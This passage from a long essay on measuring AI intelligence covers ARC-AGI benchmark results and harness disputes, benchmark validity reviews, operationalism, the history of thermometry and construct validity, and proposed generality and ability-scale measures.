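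*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted by Willison (2025), said that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Language models without extended reasoning scored zero, and the best reasoning models reached about 3 percent in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that by December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent, and a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refined a model's answers had reached 54 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November.

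ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100 percent and frontier AI 0.26 percent, and later put the best early AI score at 0.5 percent.

The scoring also moved closer to Chollet's definition. It compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that finishes in 40 scores much better than one that needs 400. A system is therefore penalized for needing more experience within the game, but still not for experience it had before the game.

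The human score of 100 percent means people can solve every game, but a typical person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

Models improved slowly and then very quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent in September, depending on the harness.

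### What the two harnesses measure

A model playing one of these games sends each action as a separate request, and the harness controls what the model can see when it chooses the next one. OpenAI complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, a step called compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

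The Decoder reported ARC Prize's answer that it used the same conditions for every company to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's features, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

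| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands) | Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |

In the adapter, the worst of the six settings scores only about three points below the best, so the choice of harness matters much more than picking the best setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had published. They compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8, but those scores came from different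 harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large gain in two months.

Critics quoted by Live Science object that rival developers cannot use the adapter, which is a good reason not to rank companies by scores obtained with it. But preserved reasoning and compaction give the model no hints about the games. They let it keep track of its earlier reasoning, as the human testers could, and OpenAI's customers get the same features. The Standard harness is harder for a model trained to work with its reasoning in view, because the model has to predict which parts it will need later and write them down.

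ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. So most of the remaining room for improvement on this test is in how a model manages its memory. If OpenAI's estimate for human testers also holds for the private games, even the lower figure is well above the average person's score.

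### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff had expected models to be less efficient than people, needing many more actions even when they solved a game.

The games cover only part of "any skill", because they have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal that the player can find. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended invention, where nobody has set the goal.

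Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra have complained about something similar. thezvi describes the model as solving extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wants. The 30 staff at Every tried it on their own work and none switched back to it, though several people working on hard mathematics praised it. These are scattered opinions from people who volunteered them, but they fit the idea that finding the goal of a small game is much easier than working out what a person means by a vague request.

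Kamradt says that for each ARC test, the designers also look for tasks that are fairly easy for people and hard or impossible for existing models. A score near zero at launch therefore partly reflects how they chose the tasks, and does not measure how far AI is from human ability in general.

### Solving puzzles by trying everything

Pfister and Jud argue that o3's score showed very little intelligence, because ARC-AGI-1 allows a method that is useless for most real problems. Every rule combines a limited number of basic operations, such as mirroring a grid or changing a colour, and a correct rule must reproduce all of a puzzle's example pairs. A system can therefore try one combination after another until it finds a rule that fits, and only then submit an answer.

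Suppose there are 30 basic operations and a rule applies four of them in order. That gives 30⁴, or 810,000, possible rules, and a computer can check them all quickly. If a rule applies ten operations, there are about 590 trillion possibilities, so the system needs some way of guessing which are worth trying. Blind search therefore explains success only on puzzles with short rules.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) directly tests how far search can get. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition scored about the same, but on secret puzzles, while Case and Danger could see theirs. Combined with that year's winning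 entry, the program reached 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard.

Case and Danger regard this as a modest form of real intelligence, while Pfister and Jud think trying out ready-made operations cannot lead to AGI. They agree that search solves some of the puzzles but disagree about whether it counts as intelligence. Pfister and Jud argue more convincingly that the puzzle designer has already done the hard part by reducing the problem to a grid and a hidden rule. Someone planning a journey has to decide what matters, such as money or time, before comparing routes. Many real decisions also can't be tried out beforehand, unlike a guess about a grid.

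Their account of o3 rests partly on how much computing power it used, which they put at $346,000, or about $3,460 a puzzle. That part of the argument is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5 percent on the same test at 17 cents a puzzle, roughly 20,000 times less. Cheaper computing and better engineering explain some of the drop, but a model that costs so little to run is unlikely to be testing rules on a similar scale.

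ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes blind trial and error by counting every action in the game. ARC Prize's replays show Astra writing down a game's objects and rules in its own compact notation, then planning several moves ahead. It may still search through possible plans, but only after building a model of the game to search in. Pfister and Jud had said that ARC-AGI-1 does not require a solver to build such a representation.

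ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost beside the score, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. But neither cost nor accuracy measures how much preparation a model has had, which Chollet's formula takes into account. A company can lower the cost per puzzle by training its model on similar puzzles beforehand, so that the model quickly recognises what it would otherwise have to work out.

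### Right answers from the wrong rule

Suppose the largest shape in the invented puzzle is also the lowest one in every example. A solver who thinks the rule is "keep the lowest shape" will still get the new grid right if its largest shape is also its lowest. Accuracy can't distinguish this solver from one who found the intended rule.

In a 2025 study, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested people and models on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a basic idea such as inside and outside. They asked for the rule in words as well as the answer. When the grids were in text form, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended idea less often and relied more on surface details. When the grids were images, accuracy fell sharply, although in many cases the models stated a correct rule but failed to apply it.

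The study weakens any claim that o3 reasoned about the puzzles as people do. However, a model's stated rule is imperfect evidence, because the model may have used a different one. The best way to check whether it chose the largest shape or the lowest is to give it another grid in which these are different shapes. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to such a check, because a player with the wrong rule will eventually make a move that doesn't work.

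### Whether the proxy failed

Developers have trained on puzzles of this kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. Larger models seem to have learned the format too. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and does not mention colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, so its training data must have included the convention. ARC Prize thinks this familiarity helps models but does not know how much.

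All four leading AI companies now report ARC scores when they release a model, so they have a reason to prepare for the test. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, according to The Decoder. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its large lead on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have come partly from practice on similar games.

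A high score on one ARC test has also been a poor predictor of the score on the next. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7 and 2.6 percent on the same tests. Such gaps would be surprising if both tests measured a single ability to learn new things. Some of the gap comes from the harness, since GPT-5.6 did much better once it could retain its earlier reasoning, and some comes from the games being harder. Still, a reader who took 92.5 percent as a general measure of learning ability would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-5.6 would do on the games.

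The scores are still informative. Nobody could have memorised solutions to secret games, and Astra solved nearly all of them with fewer actions than people needed. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97 percent. These systems can learn the rules and goal of an unfamiliar small game by playing it, which no system could do in March. For anyone who defines intelligence as what a system can do, that is a real gain in one part of it.

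The answer is less clear by Chollet's own definition, which would divide the result by everything the models had learned beforehand. If a company trained a model on 10,000 similar games, some of the model's skill came from that training, and only the company knows how many games it used. In terms of proxy failure, pressure has weakened the connection between score and efficiency, though the score still reflects a useful ability. A better test would count Astra's actions in private games of a quite different design, as Ning's puzzles allow for other models.

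### SuperARC

Hector Zenil and colleagues tried to avoid familiar puzzle formats by basing their test, SuperARC, on the mathematics behind Chollet's definition. The system sees a sequence and has to predict how it continues and write a short program that generates it. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a program that prints those five numbers is correct but doesn't capture the pattern. A program that prints the squares also gives the next number, 36, and is shorter when the sequence is long. Testers can generate new sequences without limit, so leaked answers would be of little use.

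Zenil and colleagues report that language models did poorly and that newer versions were sometimes worse than older ones. They conclude that the models rely mainly on memorised material. Their own hybrid method did better on short binary sequences.

That comparison favours their method, which uses a large precomputed table of the short sequences that simple programs produce most often. This is exactly the preparation that the test rewards, and Chollet's formula would lower the method's score heavily for it. The definition of simplicity also depends on the programming language, as it did for Legg and Hutter, and the effect is largest for short sequences. Poor results on SuperARC are good evidence that a model has trouble finding compact rules for number sequences, but they do not show that it only memorises. A model that only memorised could not have finished a game it had never seen in half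 the usual number of moves.

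## Must intelligence be defined before it is measured?

Chollet defined intelligence and then built puzzles to fit the definition. Most benchmark makers start with the tasks, and some of their benchmarks have still been useful. ImageNet ranked image classifiers reliably although nobody had agreed on what visual understanding is. So a definition may not have to come first. Some researchers insist that it does, because otherwise nobody can say what a score measures. Some hold that the test itself serves as the definition, or that definitions and measurements improve together, as they did for temperature. Others would stop using the word "intelligence" and measure something easier to define.

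### Benchmarks for general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that researchers treat as tests of general ability, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street children's book. The museum, which Grover visits, supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

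Critics object to how the makers of ImageNet and GLUE chose the contents of their benchmarks. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words built in another field for another purpose. The categories therefore range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas and got 30 proposals, then dropped many of them for practical reasons such as licences and awkward file formats. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English and did not cover what speakers imply without saying. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called it a milestone towards general AI.

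Raji and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that no dataset can measure general ability. Their reasons are that every dataset is finite and reflects the people who made it. But a poll of 1,000 people is also finite, and it can estimate how millions will vote because the pollster picks names at random from a list of voters. GLUE's makers had no list of everything that understanding English involves, so nobody can say how well their tasks represent the whole. A definition would help by settling what belongs on that list.

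Measuring performance on a concrete task, such as turning speech into text, doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for tasks like this that have a stated purpose. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks define what they are measuring. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences found 2,189 that might present such a benchmark. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the makers wanted to measure, how they defined it, how they chose and scored the questions, and what evidence they gave that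 the scores measured it.

Benchmark makers defined what they meant to measure in 78.2 percent of cases, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. So about 37 percent of all the benchmarks had a contested definition and 22 percent had none, which leaves about 41 percent with a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

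Just 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose two models answer 200 questions each and score 82 and 79 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so two equally good models could easily end up 3 points apart. Without that calculation, a reader would probably assume the first model is better.

About 39 percent of the benchmarks included questions their makers chose partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how it would do on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

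These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Whether a definition counts as contested therefore depends partly on which reviewer reads the paper. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that companies publish themselves, as well as newer ones such as Humanity's Last Exam.

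When researchers can't agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest that they at least say what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer in a test of reasoning. This, like Braganza's similar proposal, is enough to reject some scores but not to interpret the others.

### From a broad idea to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) adapts one of their measurement schemes to AI. The scheme has four levels, shown here for GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

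| Level | GSM8k |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Mathematical reasoning, which teachers, philosophers and psychologists understand in different ways |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition that says what to observe | For example, working out which arithmetic steps will solve a problem stated in words |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure | The problems, plus a rule that an answer is right only if the final number matches |
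| Measurement: the result | 55 percent correct |

The definition at the second level is only one of several possible definitions. Wallach and colleagues think the makers of mathematics benchmarks rarely finish defining the concept at this level. They usually go almost straight from the broad idea to a set of problems, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd result comes from a bad definition or a bad test.

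A model that chooses the right steps but makes a mistake in multiplication gets no credit. That is fair if mathematical reasoning includes arithmetic, but under the definition in the table, the model has reasoned correctly and the scoring rule is wrong. GSM8k's makers noticed this problem and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues point out that other testers may not, so two models' scores can differ even if the models reason equally well. They would change the test to accept an unevaluated expression, such as 12 × 7, as an answer.

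A schoolteacher who knows nothing about the software can help decide whether the definition should include arithmetic. Wallach and colleagues see this as a major advantage of writing the definition down separately. They also want researchers to check the finished scores, for example by testing whether they predict anything outside the test. On some mathematics benchmarks, scores have depended on how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should not matter under any sensible definition of reasoning.

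Bean and colleagues judge GSM8k to be a generally valid test of how well models answer grade-school mathematics questions. They see a problem only when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning. Anyone who uses a benchmark therefore needs to define the ability they claim it measures. A company can report that its model solves 95 percent of these problems without defining intelligence, but it needs a definition if it cites that figure as evidence that the model is intelligent.

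### When the test is the definition

In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in The New Republic that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, though people often quote it as a joke. He regretted that psychologists had used such a broad everyday word for something so narrow, and proposed keeping to the narrow meaning until research justified a wider one.

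In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman developed a similar idea into a general doctrine, operationalism. Einstein had shown that physicists had been calling distant events simultaneous without asking how anyone could check. Bridgman wanted to prevent such mistakes, so he held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly speaking they involve two concepts of length. By the same reasoning, each benchmark would measure a different concept of intelligence.

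If a test defines a concept, the test can never be wrong about it. The Winograd schema challenge was meant to test common sense, but its designers discovered that programs could pass it without having much. They could not have discovered this if "common sense" had simply meant passing. They also could not have objected to a model that had memorised the answers, since it would have passed too. An operationalist can add a rule that the answers must stay out of the training data, but the reason for that rule comes from an idea of common sense that is wider than the test.

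Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom nevertheless defended Boring in a 2014 article called *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously.* Their argument starts from mutualism, a theory that people's scores on different mental tests correlate because abilities help one another develop. For instance, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Over the years, this can make all the abilities correlate even if no single capacity underlies them.

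If mutualism is right, an intelligence score summarizes many abilities, much as a price index summarizes many prices. Statisticians choose the goods in a price index to suit a purpose, not to match some hidden quantity. Similarly, van der Maas and his colleagues would choose between intelligence tests mainly by how well each predicts things people care about.

This is a better position than pure operationalism because it lets researchers reject a test that predicts badly. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes good sense as a summary of this kind. But researchers have little evidence about what AI scores predict beyond other benchmark scores, so they cannot yet choose between tests this way. Mutualism is also a theory about how people develop, and language models' scores may correlate for different reasons, such as the models' size or similar training data.

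### How people learned to measure temperature

People measured temperature long before they had a satisfactory definition of it. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they did this.

People first judged temperature by touch, which can tell hot from cold and rank some things by warmth. Around 1600, experimenters built thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or liquid visibly expanded when it got warmer. These had no proper scale, but people trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people used the thermoscope to correct touch. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the bowl. People believed the instrument because they did not think the same water could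 have two temperatures at once.

To compare temperature readings from different places, scientists needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter and the heat of the human body. Even without a numerical scale, a thermoscope could show that some of these varied. The temperature of boiling water was also less steady than people had hoped, since it depended on the air pressure, the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using the steam above the water instead.

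With 0 and 100 marked on the tube, an instrument maker could divide the space between them into equal degrees. But this is only correct if the liquid expands evenly as it warms, and checking that seems to require a thermometer that is already accurate. Readings also varied with the liquid, so when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26.

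In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed. Air thermometers agreed even when he changed how much air was in them. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right.

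A theoretical definition came last, in 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He later revised the definition, and he and James Joule worked out how far real gases departed from it, which made it possible to correct the air thermometer. Much of the data behind the theory had come from the older thermometers it was now used to correct.

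Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new one to correct the old. They could begin without a finished definition, but they needed some idea of what they were looking for, including the belief that the water in the bowl had only one temperature.

### Construct validity

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers need construct validation whenever they interpret a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined" (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft, 2026). For example, there is no standard sample of anxiety to check an anxiety test against, so researchers have to predict what should happen if the test does measure anxiety, then check whether it happens.

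Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected connections a nomological network. For a reasoning benchmark, it might include the predictions that scores will rise when models have more room to write out their steps and stay the same when the names of people in the questions change. If changing the names lowers the scores, the test partly measures something else, the researchers were wrong about reasoning, or the experiment was flawed. The researchers can revise the test or the theory and try again. The whole network in effect defines reasoning, so the definition becomes more precise as the research continues.

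However, many theories can fit the same network of correlations. In 2004 Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a stricter and simpler criterion: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets this criterion because a change in temperature changes its reading. In London, a calendar is also a fair guide to the temperature, since July is warmer than January, but it fails the criterion because lighting a fire in the room does not change the date. A benchmark whose scores only followed the models' release dates would fail for the same reason.

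Borsboom's account explains how he could later defend Boring. If the mutualism theory is right, there is no single attribute of general intelligence to cause test scores, so no test can be a valid measure of it, though a score can still be a useful summary. The account is hard for psychologists to apply, because they can rarely change one ability in a person without changing others. AI researchers can apply it more easily, because they can train two copies of a model differently and see which scores change.

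*The Benchmarking Epistemology* favours a third approach, in which validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, not to the test. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it depends on, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. For example, someone might conclude from a high score on physics questions that a model can help a physicist with research. This assumes that the questions resemble the physicist's work and that the model had not seen them before. If the evidence supports only the second assumption, the researcher can still say that the model answers new physics exam questions.

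This procedure suits benchmarks well because people use the same score for many purposes, and some of those uses may be justified when others are not. But it can't establish what intelligence is, so anyone who wants to conclude that a model is intelligent still has to say what would follow if it were.

### Where the comparison with temperature breaks down

Research on human intelligence has gone through some of the same stages as research on temperature. When Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed their intelligence test in France in 1905, they relied partly on teachers' opinions of their pupils, much as the makers of thermoscopes relied on touch. Psychologists later came to trust the tests more than a teacher's opinion. For AI, the corresponding parts might look like this:

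| Temperature | Intelligence in AI systems |
|---|---|
| Touch | People's judgement that one system is cleverer than another |
| Thermoscope | A benchmark that roughly ranks systems in the expected order |
| Fixed points | Tasks whose difficulty stays the same when new systems appear |
| Regnault's comparisons | Separate sets of questions that should give the same result, such as GSM8k and GSM1k |
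| Thermodynamics | A theory that predicts what a system can do from how it learns and works |

AI researchers have many benchmarks, which are like thermoscopes, and have made some good comparisons between them. They have no agreed fixed points and no theory like thermodynamics. If those were the only differences from thermometry, they could expect to make progress in the same way, given enough time.

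Temperature is a single quantity, but intelligence may not be. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, whatever they are made of, so there is a fact about which is hotter. If one AI system is better than another at mathematics but worse at remembering what a user told it last week, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent until someone decides how much each ability matters. While at least one thermometer had to be wrong when mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings of the same temperature, a mathematics test and a memory test can both be right when they rank the two systems differently.

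The early experimenters could not be sure in advance that they were measuring a single quantity, though. In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer, which showed that heat and temperature are different. Research on AI may likewise split intelligence into several quantities. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that one scale captures a good deal, but GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories suggests that a single scale misses something important.

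AI tests also differ from thermometers in a way that better theory will not change. Developers study published tests and prepare their models for them, whereas publishing a thermometer's design does not affect how water boils. A task that was hard for every system last year may be easy now because systems have become more capable or because developers have prepared them for it, so it cannot serve as a fixed point as steam did. Regnault's method is also less reliable here, since two tests may agree because developers have prepared for both.

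### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather do without the word. They argue that people who test AI for intelligence make three assumptions: that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the important ones, and that a real capacity called intelligence explains success. They keep only the assumption about many tasks and call what it describes generality. A model's generality is its average performance over a range of tasks:

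G(M) = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability that each task comes up. The formula has no term for intelligence, and it allows the tasks in the test to change over time.

They support their proposal with charts in which models rank differently on the ARC puzzles than on a leaderboard based on people's votes. This is weak evidence against intelligence tests, because the charts don't measure how strongly the rankings disagree, and people's votes depend on an answer's style as well as its usefulness.

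Their main argument is a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a general "athletic intelligence", which doesn't exist because the three sports make incompatible demands. The third aims at generality by optimising for all three sports, and succeeds. But the third engineer knew about polo and the first left it out, so a fixed test of all three sports would have worked just as well.

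Someone also has to choose Q, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two models, just as different weights did under Legg and Hutter's formula. A company that knows what work it needs done can choose Q sensibly for itself. But nobody has a list of "all tasks", which was also the problem with GLUE.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a lot, since one model may fail only on the hardest tasks and another with the same average may fail on trivial ones. They therefore add a second measure based on difficulty. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that a model gets right, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by that share, then

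S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S.

A high Γ is supposed to mean that the model succeeds on tasks up to some difficulty and consistently fails above it, which makes it predictable. But Γ is about 3.5 for a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and about 0.4 for one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. By this measure, the weaker model is eight times as general, even though the stronger one solves all the same tasks and many harder ones. Γ is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the model can solve.

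### Rating questions and models on the same scales

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single word "intelligence" with 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it involves. On each scale, a question gets a level from 0, if it doesn't need the ability at all, to 5 or more.

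The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues illustrates the scales with a well-known puzzle. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, one has to understand that she still believes the marble is in the basket. The puzzle might therefore get level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. Its ratings agreed closely with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it is expected to get half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale.

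Questions and models have levels on the same scales, so comparing them directly can explain why a model is likely to fail a question, which an ordinary benchmark score does not. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2.

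The comparison also helps to resolve some arguments about whether models can reason. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8k and 13.3 percent on the hard version of another mathematics benchmark, OlymMATH. The model can reason up to a certain level, so someone could quote the first score to argue that it reasons well, or the second to deny it. Its levels for reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, while a typical GSM8k question demanded no more than 2 and hard OlymMATH questions demanded around 4 and sometimes 5.

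Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the benchmarks measured what their makers had intended. They required a wide spread of levels on the intended abilities and low average levels on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One set of civil service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning, but it had a wide enough spread only on knowledge of the applied and social sciences. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and a benchmark of only easy reasoning questions would fail them even if it tested nothing but reasoning.

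To see whether the ratings could predict results, the researchers trained a simple program for each model to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely the model was to get it right. They scored these predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

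For new questions from familiar tasks, the average was 0.84, about the same as for a language model trained to make the predictions directly from the text. For tasks absent from training, it was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the language model and 0.74 for a simpler method based on the words in the question. For entirely new benchmarks it fell to 0.75, but the other two methods fell much further. The estimated chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and about 4 on new benchmarks.

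*ADeLe*, an article from Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, gives the method's accuracy as about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not the share of predictions that were right. The two measures can differ widely. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been right 84.3 percent of the time, with an AUROC of only 0.5.

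An AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks is useful but far from perfect, since the program puts one pair of questions in four in the wrong order. The study also predicts answers to benchmark questions, which is easier than predicting success in a job, and it tested no model as strong as those of late 2026. Few of the questions reached level 5, so the scales will need harder questions to separate models that strong. GPT-4o may not rate those questions reliably if it can't solve them.

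The method still depends on definitions. Each of the 18 scales comes with a written description of the ability and of every level, and people could dispute those descriptions as they dispute "intelligence". But these descriptions are easier to correct. If questions with the same ratings differ greatly in difficulty for the same model, the descriptions have left something out, and researchers can revise them and test the new version. The levels also stay the same when a new model appears, which makes them the nearest thing AI researchers have to fixed points. Researchers could run a check like Regnault's by giving a model two sets of questions from unrelated sources and seeing whether both put its abilities at the same levels.
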